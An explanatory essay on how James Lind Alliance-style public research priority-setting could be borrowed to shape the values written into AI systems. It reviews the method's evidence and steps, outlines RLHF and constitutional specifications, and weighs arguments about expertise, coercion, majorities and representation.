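# Using structured public priority-setting to help decide what AI systems are aligned to

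## What joint priority-setting is, and how AI systems are given values

Joint priority-setting is a way of deciding what health research should study. Patients, carers and clinicians propose questions, weigh them against each other and agree on a short ranked list, which they then take to researchers and funders. The James Lind Alliance (JLA), a British non-profit initiative, supports the best-known version. Each JLA exercise, called a Priority Setting Partnership (or partnership for short), covers a single condition or area of care.

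A partnership on delirium, the sudden confusion that illness, surgery or medication can cause, published its list of priorities in November 2026. Dementia Researcher's *Delirium Research Priorities* (2026) lists all ten. The first is which approaches best shorten delirium and make it less severe. The third is which training best helps staff to recognise and support people who have it, and the tenth is how to tell it from other conditions, such as memory problems. All ten are what the JLA calls evidence uncertainties, which are questions that existing research has not reliably answered.

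Companies that build AI systems make a different sort of decision. They must settle and state which aims, principles and trade-offs a system should follow, a task known as value specification. A fairly small number of people inside the companies now do most of this work, and the people affected by the results have little part in it. Health research worked in a similar way for decades, with researchers and industry choosing the questions to study. The JLA set out to change that, and its record is useful to anyone who wants to involve the public in decisions about AI.

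### Why the James Lind Alliance exists

The JLA grew out of a finding about research on osteoarthritis of the knee. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon and colleagues (2000) compared the research on treatments for the condition with what the users of that research wanted. Of the published and unpublished studies they found, 59% concerned drugs and 26% surgery, which left about 15% for everything else. They then held focus groups and ran a postal survey, in which 24 of the 67 respondents put knee replacement first as a subject for research and 14 put education and advice first.

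The survey had only 67 replies, and the comparison is between a count of finished studies and respondents' preferences for new ones. A patient could think the old drug trials were well worth doing and still want the next study to be about something else. Surgery was the most popular first choice even though it already had a quarter of the studies, so neglect alone doesn't explain the preferences. The finding about drugs is clearer. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, report that patients, rheumatologists, physiotherapists and general practitioners in the knee study all had little enthusiasm for more drug trials.

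Three years later, Iain Chalmers and others found further evidence in trials that Britain's main non-commercial funders had paid for between 1980 and 2002. According to Crowe and colleagues, the Medical Research Council and the charities mostly waited for researchers to propose studies, and their trials were concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. Government health departments mostly chose the questions themselves and invited bids, and their trials covered many more kinds of treatment and a much wider range of illness. None of this money was commercial, so profit does not explain the difference. It seems to have mattered who chose the questions, although a cancer charity will fund cancer trials regardless of who chooses them.

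According to ENT and Audiology News, Chalmers founded the JLA in 2004 with John Scadding and Nick Partridge. Partridge chaired INVOLVE, which promoted public involvement in health research. They named the JLA after James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon whose scurvy trial showed that citrus fruit worked better than the other remedies of the day. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, pays for the central team at the University of Southampton, while each partnership finds its own budget. The JLA has supported more than two hundred partnerships, and *Research priorities for intensive care* (2026) describes its framework as the most widely adopted method of setting health research priorities internationally.

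The founders' diagnosis leads directly to a rule in the James Lind Alliance's *Guidebook* (2021), which bars drug companies and other commercial interests from taking part in the ranking, along with researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers. The reason given is that these groups might have a stake in the result and already have other ways to influence what gets studied. Researchers may still sit on the group that runs a partnership, where their advice is often useful.

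### Does the mismatch hold beyond knees?

Crowe and colleagues studied the first 14 partnerships, which finished between April 2007 and March 2013 and covered topics from asthma to pressure ulcers. The 149 priorities on their lists mentioned 126 treatments. For comparison, the team randomly sampled 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials from the World Health Organization's trials registry, all of which recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012. The team sorted the treatments into types and compared each type's share in the priorities and in the two sets of trials.

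| Type of treatment | JLA priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | about 30% | 11% |
| Everything else, including education, exercise, psychological therapy and the running of services | 59% | about 30% | 3% |

The gap between the first and last columns is too large for flaws in the method to explain, but it is the less surprising result because companies test what they can sell. The comparison with non-commercial trials, 18% against 37%, is more informative but less certain.

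A trials registry is a poor source of research on topics such as how a ward organises its discharges. Crowe and colleagues acknowledge this. National Elf Service's *(Mis)alliances in treatment research priorities*, a commentary on the study, treats the point as critical because other databases might have turned up more work on non-drug treatments. The way the team sorted priorities may also have widened the gap. They put priorities that named no particular treatment in an "other" class, which the table above counts among the non-drug treatments. One such priority concerned which treatments could reduce weight gain in people with schizophrenia, and the answer could well be a drug.

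The JLA's own procedure might also have had an effect. Partnerships discard questions that research has already answered, which could remove more questions about drugs because they are the most heavily tested treatments. Recent experience suggests the effect is small. Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, checked 70 questions and found that research had answered three.

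The five authors who did the counting include Chalmers, a founder of the JLA, and Katherine Cowan, who co-wrote the first edition of its guidebook. A replication by people with no tie to the method would be useful, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the figures, which the team set out category by category.

A bigger limitation is that the study pooled patients, carers and clinicians. The 18% shows that the combined group wanted something different from what researchers were doing, but not whether patients and clinicians wanted the same thing, or whose wishes prevailed where they differed. The study therefore can't rule out professional capture, in which professionals' concerns displace those of patients and carers in the result, whether or not anyone intends it. This can happen even in a list that corrects researchers' bias.

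Crowe and colleagues suggest that the mismatch persists partly because some questions, such as whether breathing exercises help asthma, never occur to researchers. The chair of a British respiratory research body said that the subject would never have emerged as so popular without the asthma partnership, and a funder later paid for a trial. They also point out that a drug trial is usually easier to design and interpret than a trial of physical therapy or of a new way to run a service. Asking patients for their priorities does not address this second cause.

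### The steps of a partnership

The James Lind Alliance's one-page outline, *How does a JLA PSP work?*, has seven numbered steps and lists long-term tracking separately as follow-up work. It is better to count tracking as an eighth step, because it takes real effort and organisers easily forget to budget for it.

1. The organisers form a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, often around 12 people. An independent adviser whom the JLA has trained chairs it, and the group fixes the scope in a public protocol.
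2. The group runs an open survey that invites patients, carers and clinicians to say what they want research to answer. It also searches existing reviews and guidelines for gaps.
3. An information specialist sets aside submissions that fall outside the scope and merges the rest into summary questions in plain language. The specialist keeps a record that links each summary question to the original submissions.
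4. The specialist or a small team checks every summary question against existing research and removes those that research has answered.
5. A second survey, the interim survey, goes out to a wide range of patients, carers and clinicians, who choose the questions that matter most to them. Their votes cut the long list to a shortlist, usually of 20 to 30.
6. At a final workshop, patients, carers and clinicians discuss and rank the shortlist in small mixed groups. The facilitators combine the groups' rankings, and the whole room agrees the Top 10.
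7. The partnership publishes the Top 10 and takes it to funders and researchers.
8. The steering group keeps track of what becomes of the priorities. Some partnerships have had more success than others in getting research started.

The first six steps normally take 12 to 18 months. The James Lind Alliance advises partnerships to allow 20 to 30 working days for the information specialist and at least one or two days a week for a coordinator. It warns that people tend to underestimate how much time the coordinator needs.

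The children's emergency care exercise by Sloane and colleagues, which ran from December 2023 to September 2024, shows how heavily the process filters and merges what people submit. In the first survey, 338 people, about two thirds of them health professionals, sent in 655 questions. The team ruled 145 of these out of scope and condensed the rest into 70 summary questions. After the evidence check and further merging, 46 went into the interim survey, which 542 people completed. Eighteen reached the workshop, where 15 professionals and 12 parents and carers settled on ten. So the final ranking came from 27 people, who worked from questions that others had already worded, combined and filtered.

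Participants can find this disconcerting. A partnership on thyroid disease received more than 7,000 responses to its first survey, and its interim survey is open until about 11 January 2027. In the introduction to the interim survey, the British Thyroid Foundation's *Have your say on the future of thyroid research*, the organisers explain that if people cannot find their own question, the team may have grouped it with others, found it already answered or judged it out of scope. Explaining this is good practice, and the explanation also shows how much power the organisers hold between the two surveys.

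Several other methods resemble the JLA's. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, catalogue more than 70 methods for generating, judging and ranking ideas. In the Delphi technique, which they date to 1963, a panel answers repeated rounds of questionnaires, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The panel need not meet, and in health it has often consisted only of experts. A 2015 Delphi survey of professionals produced the first priority list for children's emergency care in the UK and Ireland. Sloane and colleagues redid the list using the JLA method, partly because the survey had included no patients or families. In the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, a large number of experts propose research ideas and score each one against criteria fixed in advance, so a reader can see why an idea ranked where it did. Patients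 can help run it too, as in *Research priorities to reduce the impact of musculoskeletal disorders*, where a 26-member group that included people with such disorders designed and led the exercise. The Dialogue Model, from the Netherlands, consults patients and professionals separately and brings them together only after each group has formed its own priorities, which gives patients some protection against deferring to doctors. The JLA mixes the groups from the start and relies on balanced numbers and neutral facilitators to guard against that deference.

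### How a model gets its values

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begins with no particular values. Its developer first trains it on a huge quantity of text, from which it learns statistical patterns, and it then responds to any input with a likely continuation. That continuation can be very harmful. For example, if a user asks for a recipe for anthrax, the most probable answer may be the recipe (Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). Caputo describes alignment as the science of getting models to follow people's requests, preferences and values. Developers generally combine several tools to do this.

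One tool is preference data, meaning people's recorded choices between model answers. The developer shows a person two answers to the same request and asks which is better. After many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and in the usual formulation the scores relate to the choices like this:

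P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. A person is equally likely to choose either answer if the scores are equal, and about 73% likely to choose A if it scores one point higher. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

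The procedure produces values without anyone having to write them down, which is convenient but also a weakness. If 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, the blunt answer gets the higher score, and training pushes the model towards bluntness for everyone. The minority's preference only makes the blunt answer's lead somewhat smaller. The choices also don't record why a rater preferred an answer, which may have been because it was honest or because it was short.

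Another tool starts from written principles. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced a version called Constitutional AI in 2022. The developer has the model draft an answer to a difficult request, criticise the draft against a principle, and rewrite it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices are used in place of the human choices that make up ordinary preference data. People still decide the values, but by wording the principles rather than judging thousands of answers.

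Either tool may rely on a specification, a written document that states how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification can guide the people who rate answers, supply the principles for the kind of training just described, and give testers a standard to check the model against. It also gives outsiders a text they can criticize, which preference data does not.

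Company staff draft these documents and decide what goes into them. Some developers have run projects to gather public views, but the companies have kept control of the final wording. The documents can also draw on outside sources. Caputo cites Anthropic's 2023 constitution as an example of alignment researchers working with legal materials, in this case the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many governments have endorsed the Declaration, so it carries more public authority than a principle an employee came up with. Anthropic still chose the Declaration and decided how to turn it into principles for a chatbot.

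No specification can settle every case in advance, whoever writes it. Caputo compares a model to a judge with a new case. Rules and precedents often support more than one outcome, and the judge then falls back on considerations such as justice or policy. A model with a specification is in a similar position when two principles conflict or a request comes up that the specification's writers never imagined. Caputo asks whether anyone can specify in ordinary language how a decision-maker should act in truly new situations, and, if higher values have to fill the gap, whose values those should be. The comparison is limited because a higher court can overturn a judge and a legislature can change the law, whereas a member of the public who dislikes a line in a specification has no comparable way to change it.

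### Ranking questions and giving instructions

A partnership ranks questions for people to investigate, while a specification states how an AI system should act. The eighth question on the delirium list, as Dementia Researcher reports, is how professionals should best communicate with and support patients during delirium, along with their friends, families and carers. Researchers may spend years on it, and in the meantime the list gives nurses no guidance. If a hospital ward uses an AI system that talks to patients, a confused woman might ask it when her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming. The system might tell her the truth, change the subject or call a member of staff, and whoever writes its specification has to choose without waiting for the research.

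A badly chosen research priority wastes time and money, but the research may still show that the popular view was wrong. A bad instruction to an AI system takes effect in every conversation to which it applies, without a study first testing the view that won the vote.

A ranking also contains too little information for a developer to act on. If a public exercise put honesty first and kindness fourth, the developer would still not know whether to accept a lot of unkindness for a slight gain in honesty. Funders can still use a ranking because they can pay for both the first priority and the fourth. A model can't divide its support in the same way when it has to give the woman on the ward one answer.

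The James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* requires partnerships to verify that research has not already answered a question before anyone ranks it. A systematic review, which is a comprehensive summary of comparable studies, can answer a question such as whether a drug shortens delirium. Research could also establish whether the truth distresses patients with delirium, and for how long, but it could not establish how much distress is acceptable for the sake of telling them the truth.

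The James Lind Alliance says its Top 10 lists of health research priorities aim to highlight important areas for research, and it does not expect every item to be a specific research question. Funders and researchers work out the details. If a public exercise ranked choices about an AI system, someone would still have to turn the ranking into instructions for the system. Under present arrangements, the developer would do this.

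## Deciding which choices about an AI system the public should rank

How much work a developer must do on a public ranking depends on what people ranked. An organiser has at least four options for what to have people rank, and must pick one before recruiting participants because the choice determines what they need to know and who can use the result. The examples below all come from health care.

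| What people rank | Example item | What a ranking would settle | How close it is to a partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions about AI | Do people who talk to a chatbot about depression put off seeing a doctor? | What researchers should study first | The same thing |
| Unsettled questions about model behaviour | If a user says she has stopped taking her medication, should a mental health app tell her doctor? | Which cases the developer should resolve first | Close, but research alone can't answer the questions |
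| Principles | Accuracy matters more than speed | Which aims people generally put first | Fairly distant, because people rank positions instead of questions |
| Sample answers | Two replies to a confused patient who asks when her dead husband is coming | Which reply people prefer in that case | Most distant, because people judge finished answers |

### Research questions about AI

The JLA method can handle research questions about AI without any change, and one partnership, which ran from October 2016 until early 2018, covered the closely related subject of digital technology for mental health. Hollis, Sampson and colleagues report in *Identifying research priorities for digital technology in mental healthcare* that 644 people took part in the first survey. Their submissions, with a few additions from clinical guidelines, came to 1,529 questions. After filtering and merging, 134 questions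 went into the interim survey, and 27 people agreed on the Top 10 at the final workshop.

The first priority was to find out what patients gain and risk when technology replaces face-to-face care, and how the loss of human contact affects them. Other priorities included how conditions such as depression affect people's use of technology, and how best to evaluate and endorse mental health apps. Hollis and colleagues noted that the list raised a basic question about the therapeutic relationship if the therapist is a chatbot or a "virtual human".

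The partnership kept developers of mental health technology, and anyone else with a commercial interest in it, off the steering group. Staff of mental health charities and researchers who were not clinicians could join the discussion, but a decision needed at least two people with lived experience and at least two health or social care practitioners. An organiser of an AI exercise could treat the developer as this partnership treated researchers. Excluding the developer altogether would have drawbacks, because it knows what its system can do and will have to carry out the result. It could answer factual questions without having a vote.

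One of the partnership's rules was to remove questions the team considered to be about policy or quality, such as how an app that monitors treatment can ensure that the right person completes the tasks. Many questions about an AI system's values would also look like policy questions, so an organiser who copied this rule could exclude much of what the exercise was meant to collect.

No partnership devoted to AI appears to have reported since, although Top 10s on other subjects may well include questions about AI. In the nearest recent exercise, *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* by Sheikh, Ozoh and colleagues, 51 experts scored 155 research ideas using the CHNRI method. Their highest-ranked ideas concerned preparing for epidemics, for example by using AI to predict outbreaks. The mental health partnership ranked the loss of human contact first,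 but the two exercises covered such different subjects that this is weak evidence that experts and patients have different priorities.

### Behaviour, principles and sample answers

A ranking of unsettled questions about behaviour could go straight to the developer, whereas a ranking of research questions has no effect on a specification until somebody has done the research. People would describe situations that had troubled them, the organisers would merge similar ones, and participants would rank them by how much they needed an answer. If the question about the woman who stopped her medication came first, the developer would know that people wanted it resolved, but not how. Participants would not have to vote on a rule for a case they had considered for only five minutes. A smaller group could then take the top questions one at a time, with evidence and enough time to discuss them.

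Principles are easier to ask about, but the answers can be hard to act on, as two recent British exercises show. Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* reports that 89% of respondents to a Patients Association survey thought safety should be the top priority in changes to AI regulation. This gives a regulator little guidance, since hardly anyone would argue for less safety. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that 78 people who broadly reflected the UK population put accuracy first when they discussed the regulation of AI in health care. Both groups may have had the same concern, because an inaccurate diagnostic tool is also unsafe.

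The detail in the Ipsos findings is more useful than the ranking. Participants generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician, a standard that a tester could apply. They wanted human oversight particularly for riskier uses such as diagnosis, and they put safety before speed but still valued speed as a way to cut waiting times. An organiser who chooses principles should therefore write each item as a trade-off that states what would be given up. People would disagree more about "A clinician should approve every AI diagnosis, even if patients wait a day longer" than about "AI should be safe".

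Ranking sample answers produces preference data that a developer can use almost at once, but training needs far more comparisons than a workshop can make. It also matters who chose the requests and wrote the answers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI are techniques for putting values into a model, and that neither determines whose values they should be. Ethicists or the affected public could supply the judgements. Paying members of the public to compare answers therefore doesn't necessarily give them much say over a system's values, especially if the developer's own staff chose everything they compared.

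Unsettled questions about how an AI system should behave look like the best place to start. Participants can draw on their own experience, as they do in a priority-setting partnership, and the developer gets specific cases to work from rather than broad slogans. Sample answers can show participants what the alternatives would look like in practice.

### Whether to use AI at all, and other choices before release

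Asking people to rank principles or sample answers assumes that the system will exist. Someone who thinks that only a nurse should answer the confused patient cannot say so by comparing two chatbot replies. The first priority of the digital mental health partnership suggests that people want to raise this point.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose opening every stage of development to collective decisions. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. The first decision in their scheme is whether anyone should build or use an AI system for the purpose in question. Later ones concern these matters:

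- which data to collect and use
- which labels to attach to the data, who attaches them, and what to do when labellers disagree
- which architecture, or basic design, the model should have
- what the training should reward, including how to balance aims such as accuracy, fairness and cost.

They also consider ways to adjust a system's behaviour once it is in use. The proposal is conceptual, with no trial of public involvement and no recommended procedure, so it is most useful as a checklist of decisions that a priority-setting exercise might otherwise leave out.

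Bachmann and colleagues accept that the technical details of choosing a model architecture are too specialised for most people to decide directly. They point out that people may still care about what the choice affects, such as the system's environmental impact or whether anyone can explain its decisions. At other stages too, an organiser can ask the public about the consequences of a design and leave engineers to work out which design has them. Where even the consequences are hard to follow, Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, other civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public. These bodies have the expertise, but their agendas may differ from those of the people they speak for.

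Opening every stage at once would be too much for any single exercise. A sensible minimum is to accept submissions that object to using AI at all, and to agree beforehand who will receive them. For the hospital ward, they would go to the hospital, which decides staffing, rather than to the developer.

### Checking that a question is still open

A partnership asks people to rank only questions that research has left open. In the early partnerships, according to Crowe and colleagues, a question was open if no relevant and reliable systematic review from the past three years addressed it, or if such reviews showed that the answer was still uncertain. The James Lind Alliance asks partnerships to check at least the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, two sets of national clinical guidelines and guidance from the relevant medical royal colleges. Each partnership must also publish a form explaining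 how it did the check.

It takes some judgement to decide whether a review leaves an answer uncertain. A review usually gives an estimated effect with a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. Crowe and colleagues describe one criterion, which is whether that range includes zero effect. Suppose a review finds that a drug shortens an illness by two days, with a range from five days shorter to one day longer. The drug may or may not work, so the question stays open. A range from an hour shorter to an hour longer also includes zero effect, but the drug then clearly makes little difference. Grindlay, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *A proposed methodology for uncertainty extraction and verification in priority setting partnerships*, were careful to distinguish these two situations when they checked questions for a partnership on hand and wrist conditions.

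The check often removes very few questions. Grindlay and colleagues drew 89 uncertainties from published reviews, plans for reviews and guidelines, and confirmed them all, usually because there was no systematic review. They had looked for gaps stated in those documents, so a high figure was likely. But the digital mental health partnership, which started mostly from the public's own questions, found only three of 137 already answered. The James Lind Alliance's *Report of the JLA Community Workshop* (2017) notes that some other partnerships had excluded few or no questions, and that people at the workshop were interested in applying the detailed check only to the Top 10. By then, a partnership on depression had stopped relying on systematic reviews alone.

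The check is still useful because it keeps people from spending effort on matters that are already settled. A question about values needs a different test of whether it is settled, because no review of research on medical confidentiality could show whether the app should tell the woman's doctor.

Existing law may already settle a choice, in which case the public doesn't need to rank it. Suppose a daughter asks a hospital's AI system for her mother's test results. If the mother has not agreed, confidentiality law will usually forbid the system to reveal them. People could still rank how the system should refuse, and whether it should offer to call a nurse. In the case of the woman who has stopped her medication, if the law permits the app to contact her doctor but doesn't require it to, the choice remains open.

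Rights could limit which options go into the ranking. In *Ethics and health research priority setting*, Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024) describe screening criteria that rule out some options from the beginning, such as a study that would put its participants at unacceptable risk. An AI exercise could likewise exclude any option that denied a group of people equal treatment. Rights are less helpful when they conflict, as when one person's privacy threatens another's safety, and those conflicts are good candidates for public ranking.

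A law can be unjust, however, and it applies only within its own territory, while the same chatbot may serve people in many countries. Organisers should therefore record the country and date of each legal check, and keep a list of the questions that the law has settled. The James Lind Alliance similarly recommends keeping a record of questions that research has answered, because they show what patients or clinicians have not been told. A psoriasis partnership made two videos about its answered questions. If many people objected to a legal rule, the organisers could send those objections to legislators.

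A question is still open to public ranking even if the developer's specification already covers it, because the specification shows only that the company has chosen an answer. For the same reason, someone who does not work for the developer should do the legal check.

### What the case for borrowing the method assumes

The case for using a JLA-style process to shape an AI system rests on four claims:

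1. Developers' priorities differ from those of the people their systems affect.
2. A joint process reveals affected people's priorities better than the alternatives do.
3. A developer can translate the resulting ranking into a model's behaviour.
4. Someone with the power to act on the ranking will do so.

All four claims are empirical, although the word "better" in the second also involves a judgement about what the process is for. Even if all four are true, the conclusion also requires the claim that affected people's priorities ought to count, which evidence alone cannot establish.

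The mismatch that Crowe and colleagues found in health research makes the first claim plausible for AI but does not prove it. AI companies sell to many of their users directly and can lose them, which should bring the companies' priorities closer to those of their users. That pressure is weaker when a hospital buys the system and a patient has to use it. Hollis and colleagues say that researchers, technology developers and policymakers had largely set the research agenda for digital mental health, but they offer no count to compare with Crowe's. Someone could make such a count for AI fairly easily by sorting the public's submissions by topic and comparing them with the topics in a published specification.

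The digital mental health partnership partly tests the second claim. Its interim survey and its workshop ranked the same question first, and five of the final ten priorities had been in the survey's top ten. So the survey alone would have produced half of the list at far lower cost. The workshop may have improved the other half, because people heard each other's reasons, or its 27 participants may have moved away from what the 628 people who completed the survey wanted. The results fit either explanation, and which list is better depends on whether the aim is to learn people's first reactions or their views after discussion.

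The third claim depends on training methods and on how much detail the ranking contains. The fourth is doubtful even in health research. A JLA review of 22 research funders in Britain, cited by Millum and colleagues, found that none made a proposal's fit with a research priority a major or explicit part of its decisions. Those funders had no product to sell, whereas an AI company might have to give up revenue to follow a public ranking. It would probably be slower to act unless it had committed beforehand or a regulator required it to.

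Regulators may be a more promising audience than companies. In June 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026) published two reports on what patients, the public, health professionals and industry thought about AI in health care. The reports are meant to inform a national commission's recommendations on how Britain should regulate this use of AI. The commission can still ignore these views, but it offers a recognised route from public views to binding rules that a workshop reporting only to a company lacks.

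### Why affected people's priorities should count

Millum and colleagues suggest that organisers ask why a group should take part before deciding who should take part and how. They divide the reasons into instrumental ones, which depend on getting better results, and intrinsic ones, which hold whatever the results. Some instrumental reasons concern knowledge. Asking patients is usually the best way to find out what matters to them, while scientists are better placed to identify feasible research. Other instrumental reasons include building trust and making people more likely to use the results. Intrinsic reasons include respect for the people a decision affects, and a right to be represented when a government makes the decision.

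The design of the exercise depends on why the public is being involved. An organiser who wants knowledge can get it from a varied group of patients without giving them any power over the outcome. But if people have a right to a say, it isn't enough to collect their views and let a company choose among them.

Health writers offer little help on the values themselves. Millum and colleagues found that several want the people involved to choose the ranking criteria, but usually give little argument for it. Some see it as a suitable response to disagreement about which criteria are right. Steingrüber and Baum make a similar argument about AI. They argue that a developer cannot justify its system's values by proving them correct, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether a single right answer exists. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to justify the values politically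 instead.

#### Lack of expertise

Most people know little about AI and have never studied ethics, so experts might well produce better rules. One reply is that people know what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum think this reply needs more support, because people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests and any bias among experts has to be shown rather than assumed.

Another reply appeals to the wisdom of crowds, specifically Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 86% of the time with 27 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 14%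 of the time with 27 voters.

The theorem is a poor fit for a partnership. It assumes that votes are independent, but workshop participants are supposed to influence one another. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that began by doubting whether one does. Steingrüber and Baum also observe that a panel of ethicists could use the same theorem.

The argument from knowledge is stronger when it is applied narrowly. A patient who has been delirious may know how a blunt correction felt, which an ethicist might never think to ask about, but she has no special knowledge of whether two drugs interact. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining public and expert input, at least for some uses of AI. In one arrangement they describe, the public is asked which considerations matter in a case, and experts can then add any that are missing or veto particular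 ones. The experts would need to publish their reasons for a veto, because otherwise they could restore the list they would have written themselves.

#### Values that people cannot avoid

The intrinsic argument that Steingrüber and Baum find most promising concerns coercion. Suppose a company makes an AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. The company has imposed its values on a user who eats meat, but she can switch to another assistant or do the shopping herself. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to a supermarket that sells only vegan food. If the assistant became the standard way to shop, and avoiding it were very burdensome, the refusal could amount to coercion by the company.

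By this reasoning, the right to a say is strongest where people can't avoid the system. A hospital patient usually can't choose which AI system the ward uses, and someone who claims a state benefit can't take the claim to a different government. Danielle Wenner, whom Millum and colleagues quote, similarly argues that medical research shapes health systems that nobody can opt out of, so everyone may claim a voice in its priorities, including those set by private companies. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot with several rivals, unless the rivals all follow much the same values.

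Experts might prevent coercion without a public vote. They could ensure that people always had several systems with different values to choose from, although a ward is unlikely to run three. They could also use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. It gives each moral view a weight, multiplies the weight by how good or bad that view holds an action to be, and adds up the results:

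expected choiceworthiness of an action = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Here p is the weight on a view and v is the value of the action under that view. Suppose the experts put a weight of 0.3 on a view under which helping a user buy meat scores −10 and refusing scores 0. They put 0.7 on a view under which helping scores 0 and refusing scores −2 because it restricts the user's freedom. Helping then scores −3 overall and refusing scores −1.4, so the assistant refuses. The view with less weight prevails because more is at stake under it. Somebody has to choose the weights and put both views on one scale, and a user who objects to the refusal can object to those numbers too.

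#### Unjust majorities

A majority may want something unfair. For example, participants might give top priority to instructing a benefits chatbot to help migrants less than citizens with the same entitlement. Screening out options that violate rights before the ranking would remove this one, but somebody has to decide which rights count.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that every democratic procedure rests on values, such as equal votes, that some people could reject, and that the procedure can't be used to justify those values without circular reasoning. Someone must also decide how much weight to give each group's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues say that people should settle such questions democratically, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. Someone would then have to choose the council and its rules.

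A partial solution is to exclude options that would deny some people equal treatment. A majority's claim to decide depends on treating everyone as an equal, so it cannot consistently use that claim to deny some people equal treatment. This justifies only a short list of limits. If the organisers also excluded every option they found distasteful, they would be replacing the company's values with their own.

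The opposite danger is that people agree on too little. Steingrüber and Baum worry that the values everyone shares may be too limited to regulate an AI system, and that whoever adds to them will be imposing values again. A ranking does not need unanimity, so it can produce a fuller result. The people who lose must then live with rules they dislike, though they had a chance to argue against them.

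#### Affected people who are absent

That reply doesn't work for people who had no chance to take part. When someone asks a chatbot to help write a complaint about a neighbour, the answer affects the neighbour too. The confused patient can't fill in a survey while she is delirious. Partnerships let relatives and charities speak for patients, which helps if they understand the patients' wishes and don't put their own first.

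Bridget Pratt, whom Millum and colleagues quote, warns that involving disadvantaged groups can lead to "presence without voice and voice without influence". Organisers should publish a list of the affected groups that did not take part. If an option's main burden would fall on one of these groups, the ranking should be advisory rather than binding.

#### The claims of elected legislatures

Every adult citizen can normally vote for a legislature, and voters can remove its members. A workshop of 27 people has no comparable authority. This is a good reason to do the legal check first, and for the organisers to defer to a legislature if it later takes up a question the workshop has ranked.

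But a specification contains many choices that are too small, or change too often, for a statute. A parliament is unlikely to debate how a chatbot should talk to a widow with delirium. At present a company's staff make that choice, but patients, carers and nurses have a better claim to make it, through a ranking.

Another advantage of a legislature is that the losing side can try again at the next election. A public exercise needs some equivalent. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's framework for fair priority-setting, as described by Millum and colleagues, requires decisions to be public, based on relevant reasons and open to revision. An organiser could meet the last requirement by setting a date for the next ranking before the first one begins.

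## Recruiting participants and judging whom they represent

Once the organisers know what people will rank, they have to find the people. Reports of priority-setting exercises often call the participants representative, and the word can carry any of these claims:

- The group mirrors a population. Its members match the population on measured features such as age, sex and ethnicity, so an organiser can use their answers to estimate how many people in the population hold a view.
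- The group contains the relevant standpoints. Whoever sees the problem from a distinct position, such as a night nurse or a patient's daughter, has someone like them in the group. The numbers matter less.
- The group has a mandate. The people it speaks for chose its members, or authorised them in some other way, and can remove them.

A random survey of 2,000 adults can represent a country's population fairly well, but it may include few people who have had delirium, and nobody has authorised its respondents to decide anything. An elected patients' council has a mandate even if all its members are retired teachers and so aren't typical of patients. A workshop of nurses, relatives and former patients may include all the relevant perspectives, but it can't show what share of patients would prefer to be told the truth.

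Many researchers quoted in Healthtalk's *Long-term involvement and 'professionalisation'* argued that diversity is not the same as representativeness, and that nobody should expect patients who get involved to be representative. A researcher interviewed for HEXI's *Researchers' experiences of patient & public involvement* thought the need for representatives depended on the purpose, and said an organiser probably would think about them in a James Lind Alliance (JLA) exercise.

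The James Lind Alliance (JLA) mostly claims to include the relevant standpoints. It advises steering groups to seek "reasonable representation from the range of possible stakeholder groups" and a good balance of patients, carers and clinicians. It also wants the steering groups to be confident that the replies represent the community effectively. That sounds more like a claim to match the community's makeup, but the JLA sets no population figures to compare the replies with. Letting charities speak for patients comes close to claiming a mandate, although a charity's supporters have seldom voted on what its delegate should say.

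### Why the JLA sets no sample size

The first survey collects questions and does not count votes, so a question can go forward whether one person raises it or hundreds do. Suppose one in fifty of the people likely to reply would mention a certain problem. The chance that at least one of n respondents mentions it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 87% with 100 respondents and 95% with 150. After a few hundred replies, additional respondents of the same kind add very little. But if nobody who has the problem sees the survey, the chance is zero no matter how many other people reply.

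The James Lind Alliance recommends no minimum or maximum number of respondents, and prefers a varied set to a large one. It also warns that if 1,000 people each send three questions, somebody has to read 3,000 lines of text. Some steering groups limit how many questions each person can send, and others agree to stop the analysis when no new themes appear.

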